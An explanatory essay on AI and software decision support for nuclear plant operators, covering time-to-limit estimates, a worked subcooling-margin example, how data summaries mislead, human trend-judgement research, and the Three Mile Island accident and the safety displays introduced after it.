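# AI decision support for nuclear plant operators: summarised sensor data and the judgement of where a plant is heading

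## How operators judge where a reactor plant is heading

An operator support system is software that interprets plant data for nuclear control room operators and leaves the decisions to them. Engineers have written such software to check sensors, filter alarms, identify faults and forecast readings, and some now propose using language models to describe the state of the plant in sentences. All of these uses bear on how operators judge, throughout a shift, whether the plant is moving toward a limit and how soon it would get there. This is difficult to judge because the readings affect one another and automatic controls are correcting many of them while the operators watch.

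### The plant

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, nuclear fission heats the fuel, which forms the core and sits in a steel vessel. Pumps drive water, the primary coolant, up through the core under high pressure, which keeps it from boiling. The water then flows through the tubes of the steam generators, where its heat boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes. The steam spins a turbine, which drives an electric generator. A condenser then cools the steam back into water, which returns to the steam generators. Around a hundred systems support this process, according to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

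The pressurizer shows why operators cannot interpret readings one at a time. It is a tank connected to the primary coolant loop, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, and it sets the pressure of the whole loop. When the coolant warms, it expands, so water rises into the tank, compresses the steam and raises the pressure. When the coolant cools, level and pressure both fall. An operator who sees only a falling level cannot tell whether the coolant has cooled and shrunk or some of it has leaked. The temperature reading helps distinguish the two.

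Several devices act in turn to hold the pressure steady. If it rises, a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam. If it keeps rising, relief valves open, followed by the safety valves. If pressure drops, electric heaters boil more water into steam. If it still falls to a set value, the protection system trips the reactor, shutting it down rapidly. The NRC manual also describes another system that adds and removes water to keep the pressurizer at the right level.

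These controls can hide a growing disturbance from anyone reading the pressure and level gauges. While the heaters can keep up, pressure may hardly move. A small leak may barely show in the pressurizer level because the plant is replacing the lost water. The early signs are then in how hard the heaters and pumps are working, which an operator has to look for on other instruments.

### Who watches, and what acts automatically

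US rules require at least two senior operators and two operators on site for a single operating reactor, according to the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests*. The eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, defines a senior operator as someone licensed to work the controls and to direct other licensed operators. The NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a set of training slides for a boiling water reactor course, describes how a typical crew divides the work. A unit supervisor gives the orders. One operator monitors the plant continuously and must stay in the area around the reactor controls, while another runs tests and keeps the log. A shift manager has overall responsibility, and a shift technical advisor, who must be within ten minutes of the control room, advises the crew when something abnormal happens. Unlicensed operators work on equipment out in the plant.

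The required crew sizes date from 1983 and followed the accident at Three Mile Island. Before the accident, the rules required only a senior operator at the plant or on call, and one licensed person at the controls. Crew sizes may soon vary more. Under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, applicants can propose their own minimum crew and justify it by analysis, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026).

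An alarm sounds when a reading reaches a setpoint, a value engineers set in advance. When an unexpected alarm sounds, the operator silences it, tells the supervisor, takes any immediate action it calls for, checks that no other alarm arrived at the same moment, acknowledges it and opens the written procedure for that alarm. This routine suits one alarm at a time. According to the NRC slides, crews suspend it once they enter an abnormal or emergency procedure, and operators then announce only the alarms that matter to that procedure.

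Other setpoints start automatic actions, including the trip. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017), in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, explain that the time available determines whether automatic protection or operators handle an event. Automatic protection handles events that move too fast for people to diagnose, and designers set it conservatively so that it acts early enough. Operators handle slower and less clear-cut events, where they can often correct the cause and avoid a trip if they find it in time. Designers have generally judged the risk of a late or mistaken response too high, however, and have accepted the production lost to trips.

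In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Halden project, an international research programme based in Norway, describes the same arrangement as a set of loops. The innermost loop is ordinary automatic control, such as a controller that holds the level of a tank. A separate safety loop shuts the plant down if something goes wrong. The operators close the outer loop, using their screens and procedures. AI decision support belongs in this outer loop, where it can affect the plant only by changing what a person does.

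### Value, direction, rate and margin

The NRC slides list "Report parameters with units, trend and rate" among the habits for spoken communication. An operator who follows this tells a colleague the value of a reading, which direction it is moving, and how fast. A fourth quantity, the margin, is the distance between a plant condition and the limit it must not cross, in the units of that condition.

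From margin and rate comes an estimate of the time left:

time margin = margin ÷ rate of movement toward the limit

In a hypothetical tank with a level of 60% and an automatic trip at 20%, the margin is 40 percentage points. If the level is steady, the tank is not approaching the limit. If the level is falling by 2 points a minute, the time margin is 40 ÷ 2 = 20 minutes. If it is falling by 0.1 points a minute, the crew has 400 minutes, long enough to call in help. A gauge that displayed only the present level would show 60% in all three cases.

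The formula assumes a constant rate. If a tank has a worsening leak, the level might be falling by 2 points a minute now, with that rate growing by 0.4 points a minute every minute. After *t* minutes the level has fallen by 2*t* + 0.2*t*² points, which reaches 40 when *t* is 10. The simple estimate of 20 minutes is twice the time the crew has. The formula can also underestimate the time, since a control system may stop the fall long before the level reaches the limit. Some limits also change. The coolant's boiling point depends on its pressure, so the margin to boiling can shrink because the coolant is getting hotter and because falling pressure is lowering its boiling point.

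### Situation awareness

To judge where a plant is heading, an operator needs what psychologists and engineers call situation awareness. The usual account of it, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. IEEE's overview *Situational Awareness* describes the first as perception of the elements in the environment, including how they are changing, and gives the example of an operator watching process temperatures. At the second level, comprehension, the operator combines separate cues into a picture of what is happening. At the third, projection, the operator works out how the situation will develop if nobody acts.

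Operators judge direction at more than one level. Seeing that the pressurizer level is falling is perception. Recognising that the level, the temperature and the flow of make-up water together fit a leak is comprehension. Judging that the whole plant is heading for a trip in perhaps twenty minutes is projection. Projection depends on the other two, but a crew can read every instrument correctly and still misjudge where the plant is heading.

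Endsley's list of typical errors treats failures of projection, the last level, separately. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, a study of 200 reported incidents in hospitals, reproduces the list, which attributes these failures to either a missing or incomplete mental model of the system or "Over-projection of current trends". The tank example shows the second error, because the fall was about to stop. A display that draws a straight line from the last few readings to the limit would encourage this error.

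Ulrich and colleagues define situation awareness for a nuclear plant as an accurate understanding of its state and configuration, including the control systems, the physics of the process and the safety limits in force. This definition mostly describes the present, but operators need the same knowledge to make a sound projection of where the plant is heading. For instance, an operator cannot say whether a pressure drop will continue without some idea of what the heaters will do next.

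### From single gauges to screens

Older, analogue control rooms took shape from the 1940s. Designers wired each indicator to its own sensor, so a gauge showed one pressure, flow or temperature, and nothing in the room combined the readings. Alarm lights ran along the top of tall boards, with the main instruments near eye level and the switches below. Operators walked from panel to panel and combined the readings in their heads to work out what the plant was doing. Alarms gave limited help because each one compared a single reading with a single threshold, without accounting for the rest of the plant.

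Digital control rooms changed this, according to the Idaho report. A screen can bring together readings that used to be metres apart, graph a reading over recent time (a trend display), and calculate quantities that operators or their technical staff once worked out by hand, such as the overall loss of cooling after a pump fails. Alarm software can take the operating state into account, so alarms meant for steady running don't go off during every start-up.

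The same screens can also hide readings. The old boards showed every indicator at once, but on a digital system operators switch between windows, and an important reading may be in one that nobody has open. Designers responded with large overview displays that the whole crew can see. Ulrich and colleagues point out that a better layout does not necessarily reduce how much the operator has to watch, and that an important change can still go unnoticed among so many indicators. An alarm will eventually sound, but perhaps only when the plant already needs corrective action. They compare the designs by reasoning and do not measure how often crews miss things in either kind of control room.

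Many US plants have partly digital control rooms. Replacing a whole control room would mean a long and expensive shutdown, so utilities typically convert one system or one board during each refuelling outage. An operator may therefore have a digital trend for one system and a row of separate gauges for the next.

### What support software can do

Support systems can combine some of the sensor data for operators. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) starts with a small leak in the cooling system, which may not be readily apparent until it reaches a critical threshold. The paper proposes software to help operators detect, validate, diagnose and mitigate such a fault, monitor the plant, and recover. The software is meant strictly to advise operators, not to control the plant.

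Signal validation checks whether a sensor reading is credible. If three instruments measure the same pressure and one drifts away from the other two over a month, software can flag it before a crew relies on it. Bye recalls that the Halden project used an early form of machine learning in the 1990s to validate signals and calibrate instruments.

Alarm filtering deals with the alarms that follow a fault. A failed pump may set off alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperature within seconds, and a filter can present them as one group so that operators can find the original failure more easily. But Bye notes that operators often use the pattern of alarms to get an overview of the plant, and a filter that hides some alarms changes that pattern.

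Diagnosis links a change in the readings to a cause. In the Idaho system, a fault-detection program can match a slowly falling value to a leak in a particular part of the plant and notify the operator before any setpoint alarm goes off. Prediction estimates how the readings will change. A display might show that the tank in the earlier example will reach its trip point in 20 minutes. One aim that Ulrich and colleagues set for such systems is to forecast "how long the operators have to intercede in undesirable trends".

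Description in words is the newest of the five. A language model might report that the pressurizer level is falling slowly while make-up water flow has risen, and that a small leak would explain both. Bye asks whether such a model should offer possible causes for the crew to explore or give a final diagnosis, and whether operators would keep trusting it when it was wrong. He observes that people sometimes trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

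Each of these functions replaces many readings with fewer, or with a statement about them, so some information is lost. For example, if a display averages two coolant temperatures and one rises by three degrees while the other falls by three, the average does not move, though both halves of the plant have changed. A diagnosis can also do harm by misdirecting operators. The overview display in the Idaho system highlights the component that the software has diagnosed as faulty, so that operators will look there first. This saves time that the crew may badly need if the diagnosis is right, but a wrong diagnosis may lead them to spend that time on a healthy valve while the real fault develops elsewhere.

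Without a support system, an operator has to combine all the readings alone and may finish too late. Evaluations of any such system should therefore ask when combining readings helps an operator see a limit approaching and when it hinders them.

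## A worked calculation: two falling readings and a shrinking margin

The subcooling margin is how many degrees the reactor coolant is below its boiling point at the current pressure. No single sensor measures it, so a person or a program must calculate it from the coolant's temperature and pressure. An idealised example shows how watching the two readings separately can mislead an operator. The same numbers can then be used to test different ways of summarising plant data.

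### The example

Suppose the coolant leaving the core of a pressurised water reactor is at 325 °C and 15.5 megapascals (MPa), about 150 times atmospheric pressure. A fault then makes the pressure fall by 0.55 MPa a minute and the temperature by 2.5 °C a minute. Both rates stay constant, and neither the control systems nor the operators intervene.

At the starting pressure water boils at about 345 °C, so the margin is about 20 °C. Calculating the margin as the pressure falls requires the boiling point at each lower pressure. Steam tables, such as those from NIST, the US standards institute, list these boiling points. The values below come from an equation published by IAPWS, the international association for the properties of water and steam. Readers can check the row for minute 10, when the pressure is 10 MPa, because the test values IAPWS prints with the equation include the boiling point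 at that pressure, 584.149 kelvins, or 311.0 °C.

| Minute | Pressure (MPa) | Boiling point (°C) | Coolant (°C) | Margin (°C) | Margin shrinks by (°C a minute) | Margin ÷ rate (minutes) | Actual time to boiling (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 | 344.8 | 325.0 | 19.8 | 0.36 | 55 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 12.75 | 329.3 | 312.5 | 16.8 | 0.84 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 311.0 | 300.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 7 | 5.3 |
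| 15 | 7.25 | 288.2 | 287.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The coolant temperature is falling, but the boiling point is falling slightly faster. At the start, the boiling point drops by 2.9 °C a minute and the coolant temperature by 2.5 °C, so the margin shrinks by only 0.4 °C a minute. Someone who watched only the temperature could think the coolant was moving away from boiling.

The margin then shrinks faster and faster, although both readings fall at a steady rate. This happens because the boiling point is more sensitive to pressure when the pressure is lower. Losing one megapascal lowers the boiling point by about 5 °C near 15.5 MPa, about 7 °C near 10 MPa, and more than 9 °C near 7 MPa. By minute 15 the boiling point is falling by 5.2 °C a minute, twice as fast as the coolant temperature.

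A straight line through the margins at minutes 0 and 10 overestimates the time left before the coolant boils. The margin shrinks by 8.8 °C in those ten minutes, or 0.88 °C a minute, and at that rate it would reach zero at about minute 22. The coolant actually boils soon after minute 15, so a crew relying on the straight line at minute 10 would believe it had more than twelve minutes left when it had about five.

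Using the rate at each moment, as in the time margin formula, helps but still predicts boiling too late. At minute 0 the formula predicts boiling in 55 minutes, and at minute 5 it predicts boiling in 20. The estimate drops by 35 minutes in five minutes. If the margin were shrinking at a constant rate, the time margin would fall by one minute per minute, so a faster fall is a sign that the approach to boiling is speeding up.

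A better method is to extrapolate the pressure and the temperature separately and then calculate the boiling point for each future pressure. In this example that gives 15.3 minutes from any starting point, because both readings fall in straight lines. Readings in a plant would seldom do so for long. The order of the steps still matters, and any software that predicts the time to a limit must extrapolate either the readings or the margin.

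In a real reactor, the protection system would trip the plant on low pressure early in such a sequence. Power would drop at once, and the readings would no longer follow these rates. The margin would still matter, because the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after a trip, and liquid water has to carry that heat away. If the coolant boils, steam can collect and eventually uncover the fuel. After the Three Mile Island accident, control rooms gained a subcooling meter to display this margin directly.

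### The same data in five summaries

A weighted health index combines many conditions into one score. Suppose an index covers ten conditions, scores each as a percentage of its normal margin and takes the plain average. At minute 15 the subcooling score is 4. If the other nine conditions are all at 100, the index is 90, down from 96 at minute 10. Even when the coolant boils, the index loses only ten points. Giving subcooling 30% of the weight would lower the index at minute 15 to 71. That drop is more noticeable, but an operator could still read 71 as a plant in fair condition rather than one less than a minute from boiling.

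Opposite changes can also cancel out, as with the two averaged coolant temperatures. Between minutes 10 and 12 the subcooling score falls by 18 points, and an 18-point recovery in any other score would hide the fall. An index that showed the lowest score instead of the average would avoid this, though operators would need to know which condition that score measured.

A traffic-light colour keeps the subcooling margin separate but reduces it to three values. If the light is green above 15 °C, amber between 15 and 5 °C, and red below 5 °C, it turns amber just before minute 7 and red just after minute 13, about two minutes before boiling. During the six minutes in between, the margin shrinks by two-thirds and its rate of shrinking doubles, but the light stays amber. It would also be amber if the margin were recovering within that range. Higher thresholds would turn the light red earlier but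 would also produce more warnings in events that pose no threat.

Smoothing takes the jitter out of a noisy reading. A common method, the first-order filter, moves the displayed value toward the latest reading at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

rate of change of displayed value = (reading − displayed value) ÷ *τ*

Here *τ* is the filter's time constant, and a longer one gives a steadier displayed value. When a reading falls steadily, the displayed value soon falls at the same rate. From the equation, the gap between the two is then *τ* times the slope.

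With a time constant of two minutes, the displayed pressure would be 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 MPa too high and the displayed temperature 2 × 2.5 = 5 °C too high. At minute 15, when the true margin is 0.7 °C, the margin calculated from these two values would be 5.5 °C, which was the true margin two minutes earlier. Smoothing only one reading makes the error larger. Smoothing only the pressure gives a margin of 10.5 °C, and smoothing only the temperature gives −4.3 °C, as if the coolant were already boiling. Two minutes is a long time constant, and one of ten seconds would cut the lags to a twelfth. But an engineer who checked each filter separately might find nothing wrong with either.

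Arrows beside the readings show which way each is moving but not how fast. In the example, both arrows point down throughout. They would also both point down if the pressure fell by only 0.1 MPa a minute, although the margin would at first grow by about 2 °C a minute. At 0.4 MPa a minute, the margin would widen for about eight minutes, from 19.8 to 21.6 °C, and then start to shrink, with both arrows still pointing down. Whether the margin grows or shrinks depends on how the two rates compare, which the arrows don't show. A third arrow for the margin would show its direction, but not how much time is left.

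How much information a sentence loses depends on its wording. At minute 10 a program could report that pressure and temperature are decreasing gradually and that the coolant remains subcooled. That would be true, but it would reassure a crew with only about five minutes left before the coolant boils. The program could instead report a margin of 11 °C, shrinking by 1.5 °C a minute and accelerating, with boiling expected in about five minutes if both readings keep falling as they are. This version keeps the information that the index, the light and the arrows lose. It still describes only the moment it was written, and two minutes later the margin is down to 7.5 °C. A reader also can't check the word "accelerating" without a graph or a list of past values.

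### Noise and delay in estimating a rate

So far the rates have been exact. In a plant, software has to estimate them from readings that scatter around the true value, usually by fitting a straight line through the most recent ones. If the *N* readings are evenly spaced by a time Δ*t*, and each has an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, the variance of the fitted slope is

12*σ*² ÷ (Δ*t*² × *N* × (*N*² − 1))

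The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the slope. For a large *N*, the variance falls with the cube of the window's length, so doubling the window cuts the variance to about an eighth.

Suppose software computes the margin every six seconds with a random error of 0.5 °C. A one-minute window contains 10 values, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.55 °C a minute. Extending the window to five minutes raises the number of values to 50 and reduces the standard error to 0.05 °C a minute, one-eleventh of the one-minute figure.

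A longer window adds delay, because a line fitted through the last five minutes gives roughly the slope at the middle of the window, two and a half minutes ago. At minute 10 the margin is shrinking by 1.5 °C a minute, but the five-minute fit gives about 1.2. Dividing the margin by that slope gives nine and a half minutes to boiling, a steady and precise figure that is nearly twice the true time. The one-minute fit lags by only half a minute, but its noise alone would make the estimate vary between roughly five and twelve minutes. Sampling more often within the same window reduces the noise only as long as the errors are independent, and errors in readings taken very close together often are not.

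People who judge a trend by eye face a similar limit. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, in *Graphicacy across Age, Education, and Culture*, asked 3,943 people whether noisy scatterplots went up or down. The answers followed the *t*-value, which is the slope divided by its standard error. At the start of the example, a one-minute graph of the margin has a *t*-value of about 0.65, too small for anyone to see the trend reliably. A graph of the first five minutes has a *t*-value of about 12, and the decline would be obvious.

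### Why raw readings are not a neutral baseline

Showing operators the raw readings avoids the losses that come with any summary, but a designer still has to choose how to display them. The time span on a graph largely determines whether the operator will notice a fall in pressure. If the pressure axis runs from 0 to 20 MPa, the fall over one minute of the example covers less than 3% of the graph's height and looks almost flat. The fall over fifteen minutes covers about 40%.

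The operator also has to combine the readings, and experiments show that people make consistent mistakes in similar tasks. Some of the clearest evidence concerns accumulation, how a quantity rises or falls depending on what flows in and out, as the water in a pressurizer does. If a leak removes water faster than the make-up system replaces it, the level keeps falling, even as the make-up flow increases, until the two flows are equal.

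Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tested this kind of reasoning by showing 173 graduate students a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store in each of 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all could read the graph, with 96% correctly identifying the minute when most people entered and 95% the minute when most left. But only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, which was when the two lines crossed, and only 31% could tell when it was emptiest.

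The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the number of people was changing fastest. For instance, 29% thought the store was fullest when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, although it kept filling for another five minutes. The researchers call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a quantity follows the same pattern as the flows that change it. An operator who made this mistake might see the make-up flow rising and conclude that the level was rising too.

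Further experiments ruled out several easy explanations. Using a simpler version with 12 minutes of data did not reliably improve the answers, and neither did replacing the line graph with bars, a table or written sentences. Telling the story with a bathtub or two cars instead of the store made no significant difference. In another experiment, the experimenters told students which answers were wrong and let them leave early once all their answers were right. Only 16% found when the store was fullest on the first try, and 28% had found it by the second.

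In the last experiment, 282 students drew how the number of people in the store would change, given one of eight patterns of arrivals and departures. In one pattern, departures are constant and arrivals start lower and rise until they match, which closely resembles a leak that the make-up system gradually catches up with. The number in the store should fall more and more slowly until it levels off. About 42% of the students given this pattern drew the number wrongly, and most of those copied the shape of a flow.

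Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that how experimenters present the problem may hide what people understand. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the failure with 400 participants but also found several variables that affect the answers. If presentation is a large part of the cause, better displays could help more than the experiments with bars and tables suggest.

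### Judging an approach that speeds up

The difficulty in the boiling example is acceleration, which psychologists have studied mainly through exponential growth, where a quantity multiplies by the same factor at each step. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe earlier results with a simple model. If the true factor is e^*b*, people continue the series as if it were *α*e^(*βb*), where *α* is usually close to 1 and *β* is about 0.2 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 should reach about 22,000 after five more steps. Under the model, with *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, a person would expect about 400.

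One of their own experiments resembles judging when a margin will run out. They gave 27 students 72 graphs, each with a rising curve and a falling curve, and asked which would reach the edge of the graph first. Both would always reach it at the same moment, but one approached quickly and slowed down while the other approached slowly and sped up. The students chose the curve that was slowing down in 67% of their answers, and whether it was rising or falling made almost no difference. People therefore tend to expect a curve that is speeding up to reach a limit later than it will.

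The effect was large for the most sharply bent curves and absent for the gentlest. The subcooling margin in the example is shrinking nearly eight times as fast at the end as at the start. That ratio is just above the range where Timmers and Wagenaar found no effect. Their result therefore predicts at most a mild illusion here, and a stronger one in a fault that worsens faster, such as a rapidly growing leak.

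In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students three, five or seven numbers from the same growing series. Students who saw three numbers gave predictions about three times as high as those who saw seven. Their predictions were closer to the right answer, but still far too low. The researchers had expected this because people seem to judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, and those differences are smaller when there are more values. If the same holds in a control room, a list of readings that updates every second could make a change look less urgent than one that updates every minute.

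These early findings need some caution, because Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged an influential and still much-cited study in this field to be seriously flawed. But newer work supports the main result. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants each judged 20 figures during the COVID-19 epidemic. They underestimated growth most on ordinary scales and came close to the right values on logarithmic ones, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

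The best format also depends on the judgement people have to make. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID‑19?*, ran three experiments with 1,565 participants. People forecast case numbers more accurately from a table than from a line graph, but those who saw the graph were more confident, so designers cannot assume that operators will be most accurate with the format they feel surest about. In the department store task, by contrast, graphs were better than tables and sentences for finding the peaks of the flows, and no format reliably helped people work out how full the store was.

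### From students to trained operators

None of these experiments tested licensed operators. The participants were students or members of the public who worked alone on unfamiliar problems, and most had only seconds or minutes for each. Operators know their plant, work in crews and follow procedures. They also have to infer less, because they have instruments. A pressurizer's level gauge, for example, shows the present level, whereas the students had to infer the number of people in the store from the flows. The operators' harder task is to judge what the level will do next, which requires reasoning about the flows.

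Training probably would not remove these errors entirely. The students in the department store experiment knew more mathematics than the task required, and neither familiar stories nor incentives helped them much. An operator may know that the boiling point falls with pressure but not know, without a calculation, that it falls almost twice as fast per megapascal at 7 MPa as at 15 MPa. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which errors to look for in a control room than of how often crews make them. Researchers could test this directly by showing licensed crews in a simulator two falling readings like those in the example, with and without a computed margin, and asking them at intervals when the coolant will boil.

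## Three Mile Island and the displays built in response

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was running at 97% power when the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped. By about 8 a.m., roughly half of the reactor's fuel had melted. The operators had gauges for coolant pressure, coolant temperature and pressurizer level. They could have worked out from the pressure and temperature together that the reactor was losing water, but for more than two hours they acted as if it had plenty.

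### The first six minutes

Without feedwater, the steam generators removed less heat, so the primary coolant warmed and the pressurizer level and pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor tripped eight seconds after the pumps stopped. All of this was normal. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure then dropped, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

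| Time after the pumps stopped | Coolant pressure | Pressurizer level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 seconds | Rising | Rising | The relief valve opens at 15.5 MPa and the reactor trips |
| 13 seconds | Falling past 15.2 MPa | Near its first peak | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 48 seconds | Falling | Rising again | Pumps add more water than the valve releases |
| 2 minutes | Dropping sharply | Rising | Emergency injection starts automatically |
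| About 4½ minutes | Falling | Rising | An operator cuts the injection |
| 5½ minutes | Low enough for the coolant to boil | Rising | Steam forms in the coolant loop |

The crew did not know that the valve was open, because its indicator light showed the command sent to the valve rather than its position. The light came on when the mechanism that opened the valve received electric power, and went out when the power stopped. The plant had added this light after the valve stuck open during start-up tests. When the light went out, the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

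Emergency injection, which pumps water into the reactor after a leak, delivered about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. After two and a half minutes, the operator Edward Frederick stopped one of its two pumps and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Frederick testified that the fast-rising water level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". About a minute later, the coolant began to boil. Because the level was still rising, the crew drained more water from the loop.

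### Why level and pressure moved apart

In normal operation, the pressurizer is the only part of the primary loop that contains steam. If the loop loses water, the pressurizer level falls, so operators could use that level to judge how much water the whole loop held.

At Three Mile Island the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, where the steam is. As steam escaped, the pressure in the pressurizer dropped and water flowed up into it from the loop. The pumps were also adding water faster than the valve released it. Meanwhile the steam generators had boiled dry because two valves in their emergency water supply were shut, so the coolant was warming and expanding again. All of these effects raised the water level in the pressurizer.

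Boiling then raised the pressurizer level further. At 7 MPa, steam takes up about 20 times as much space as the same mass of water. If 1% of the water in a full loop boiled, the contents would need about 19% more space, and much of the displaced water would go into the pressurizer. The level could therefore rise while the reactor was losing water. The gauge was working, so software that checked it for faults would have found none. The mistake was using the pressurizer level to judge how much water was in the reactor.

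Training made this mistake likely, and no instrument showed the total amount of coolant. Operators expected a leak to lower both pressure and level, and neither their training nor their procedures covered the two moving in opposite directions. Their instructors had also taught them not to let the system "go solid", which means filling the pressurizer completely. Water hardly compresses, so without a cushion of steam a small change in its volume can cause a large and possibly damaging change in pressure. The familiar response to a high level was therefore to reduce the flow of water. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, who arrived at 4:45 a.m., had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low.

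Pressure and temperature together would have been a better guide. After injection began, the temperature stayed constant while the pressure kept falling, which lowered the boiling point toward the coolant temperature. The operators would have had to work out for themselves that this gap, the subcooling margin, was shrinking, and they were concentrating on the level.

### The clues over the next two hours

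Several other readings pointed to an open valve, but the crew had an explanation for the most direct one, the high temperature of the drain pipe below the valve. One emergency procedure listed a pipe temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285 °F (141 °C). William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled readings of around 230 °F and put them down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The pipe had also run hot before the accident, because the relief valve or another valve was leaking slightly. The gauge was behind the main panel, out of the operators' sight.

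At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. The temperature and pressure in the building rose, and the crew turned on fans and cooling equipment. When Frederick learned that the sump held more than six feet of water, he recommended stopping the sump pumps, since he did not know where the water came from and it might be radioactive. Each response was reasonable for the reading that prompted it, but the readings together meant that coolant was leaking into the building.

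About 100 alarms had gone off within the first few minutes. Craig Faust, another operator, later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, said in a statement for the accident's fortieth anniversary that the alarm printer had an hour-long backlog, and that an operator cleared it by dumping the logs, which destroyed almost all the data from a 90-minute period.

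Soon after 5 a.m. the four main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage and shut down two at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core. By 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the core. At 6:22 the operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to do. The operators did not restore strong injection for nearly another hour, and then they ran it for only 18 minutes.

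The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that equipment failures had helped keep the crew from recognising the plant's condition, and that poor training had left them unprepared. It judged that the operators' actions turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident. A better display could have shown the shrinking margin, but it is uncertain how much this would have helped, because the crew had already explained away one direct sign of the open valve and might have doubted another.

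### What the NRC required

*Experience in the review of utility control room design review* recounts that the commission also criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment, ignoring people and tolerating outdated control rooms. The Rogovin report, from a second inquiry, called for better displays. An NRC task force then recommended that every plant install a safety parameter display system, a compact display of the readings most important to safety.

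The NRC adopted this requirement in November 1980, in a document called NUREG-0737, and clarified it in a supplement in December 1982, according to *Safety parameter display systems*, a review of the first ten years. The display was to help operators determine the plant's safety status quickly and reliably. Blackman and Gilmore (1984), in *Interactive Simulator Evaluation for CRT-Generated Displays*, list the functions that another NRC document, NUREG-0696, used to define safety status:

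- controlling the nuclear reaction
- cooling the core and removing heat from the primary system
- keeping the coolant system intact
- controlling radioactivity
- keeping the containment building intact

The display had to help operators detect a threat to any of these functions. Helping them identify its cause or follow the effects of their own actions was optional. In 1988 the NRC published NUREG-1342, which gave sample readings for each function. According to the NRC's *Control Room Design*, NUREG-1342 added no requirements, and the binding ones remained in the 1982 supplement.

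The subcooling meter was a simpler addition. At Three Mile Island it would have reached zero after five and a half minutes, while the pressurizer level was still rising. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Advanced Information Systems Design* (2000), a technical review for the NRC, gives 32 °F (18 °C) as a typical alarm setting for a low margin, which allows for some instrument error. In the worked example of falling pressure and temperature, this alarm would sound just before minute 4, more than eleven minutes before boiling.

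But once the coolant is boiling, the meter cannot show how much water is left. It reads about zero whether the loop has lost a twentieth of its water or a third. Operators then need other readings, such as the water level in the reactor vessel and the temperature at the top of the core, both of which NUREG-1342 recommends.

The NRC surveyed displays at operating reactors and found malfunctions. It reported them in *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986), which it sent to every plant with an operating licence or construction permit. The NRC suggested that plants check for similar problems but did not require any specific action.

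### The first safety displays in a simulator

Some of the first displays drew the readings as a shape. In a star display, also called a polar display, each reading has a spoke, and lines join the values on neighbouring spokes. Designers scale the spokes so that normal values lie at equal distances from the centre and form a regular polygon. If pressure falls while pressurizer level rises, one corner moves inward and another outward. An operator can see at a glance that the shape is distorted, and with practice may learn which distortions go with which faults. But the shape shows only present values, so a corner that is moving fast looks the same as one that has stopped unless the display also draws earlier shapes.

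David Woods of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, worked with Wise and Hanes on early tests of such displays in 1980 and 1981. *Evaluation of safety parameter display concepts*, the final report, describes how licensed operators in refresher training responded to seven simulated accidents with one of two prototypes. One prototype relied on trend graphs. The other, a Westinghouse design, included a polar display and a page that combined the main plant readings. Woods later summarised the results for the NRC in an appendix to a memorandum by Dick (1983), *Meeting Summary, Westinghouse Report WCAP-10170*.

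Crews consulted the Westinghouse prototype 40 times, and Woods classed 36 of these as successful. They consulted the other prototype about two dozen times, with fewer than ten successes. The polar display helped crews notice that a problem had started, but they used it less than they might have because it was unfamiliar. They used the page of combined readings most.

The trend graphs failed largely because of their design. They updated only every 30 seconds, averaged the data over 30 seconds and took ten seconds to appear, so the newest value on the screen could show the plant as it was nearly a minute earlier. Their logarithmic scales also hid peaks, low points and rates of change, although such scales had helped people judge exponential growth in the epidemic experiments. Operators mostly ignored the graphs and read the latest number beside them. The test is therefore evidence only against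 slow and badly scaled trend displays.

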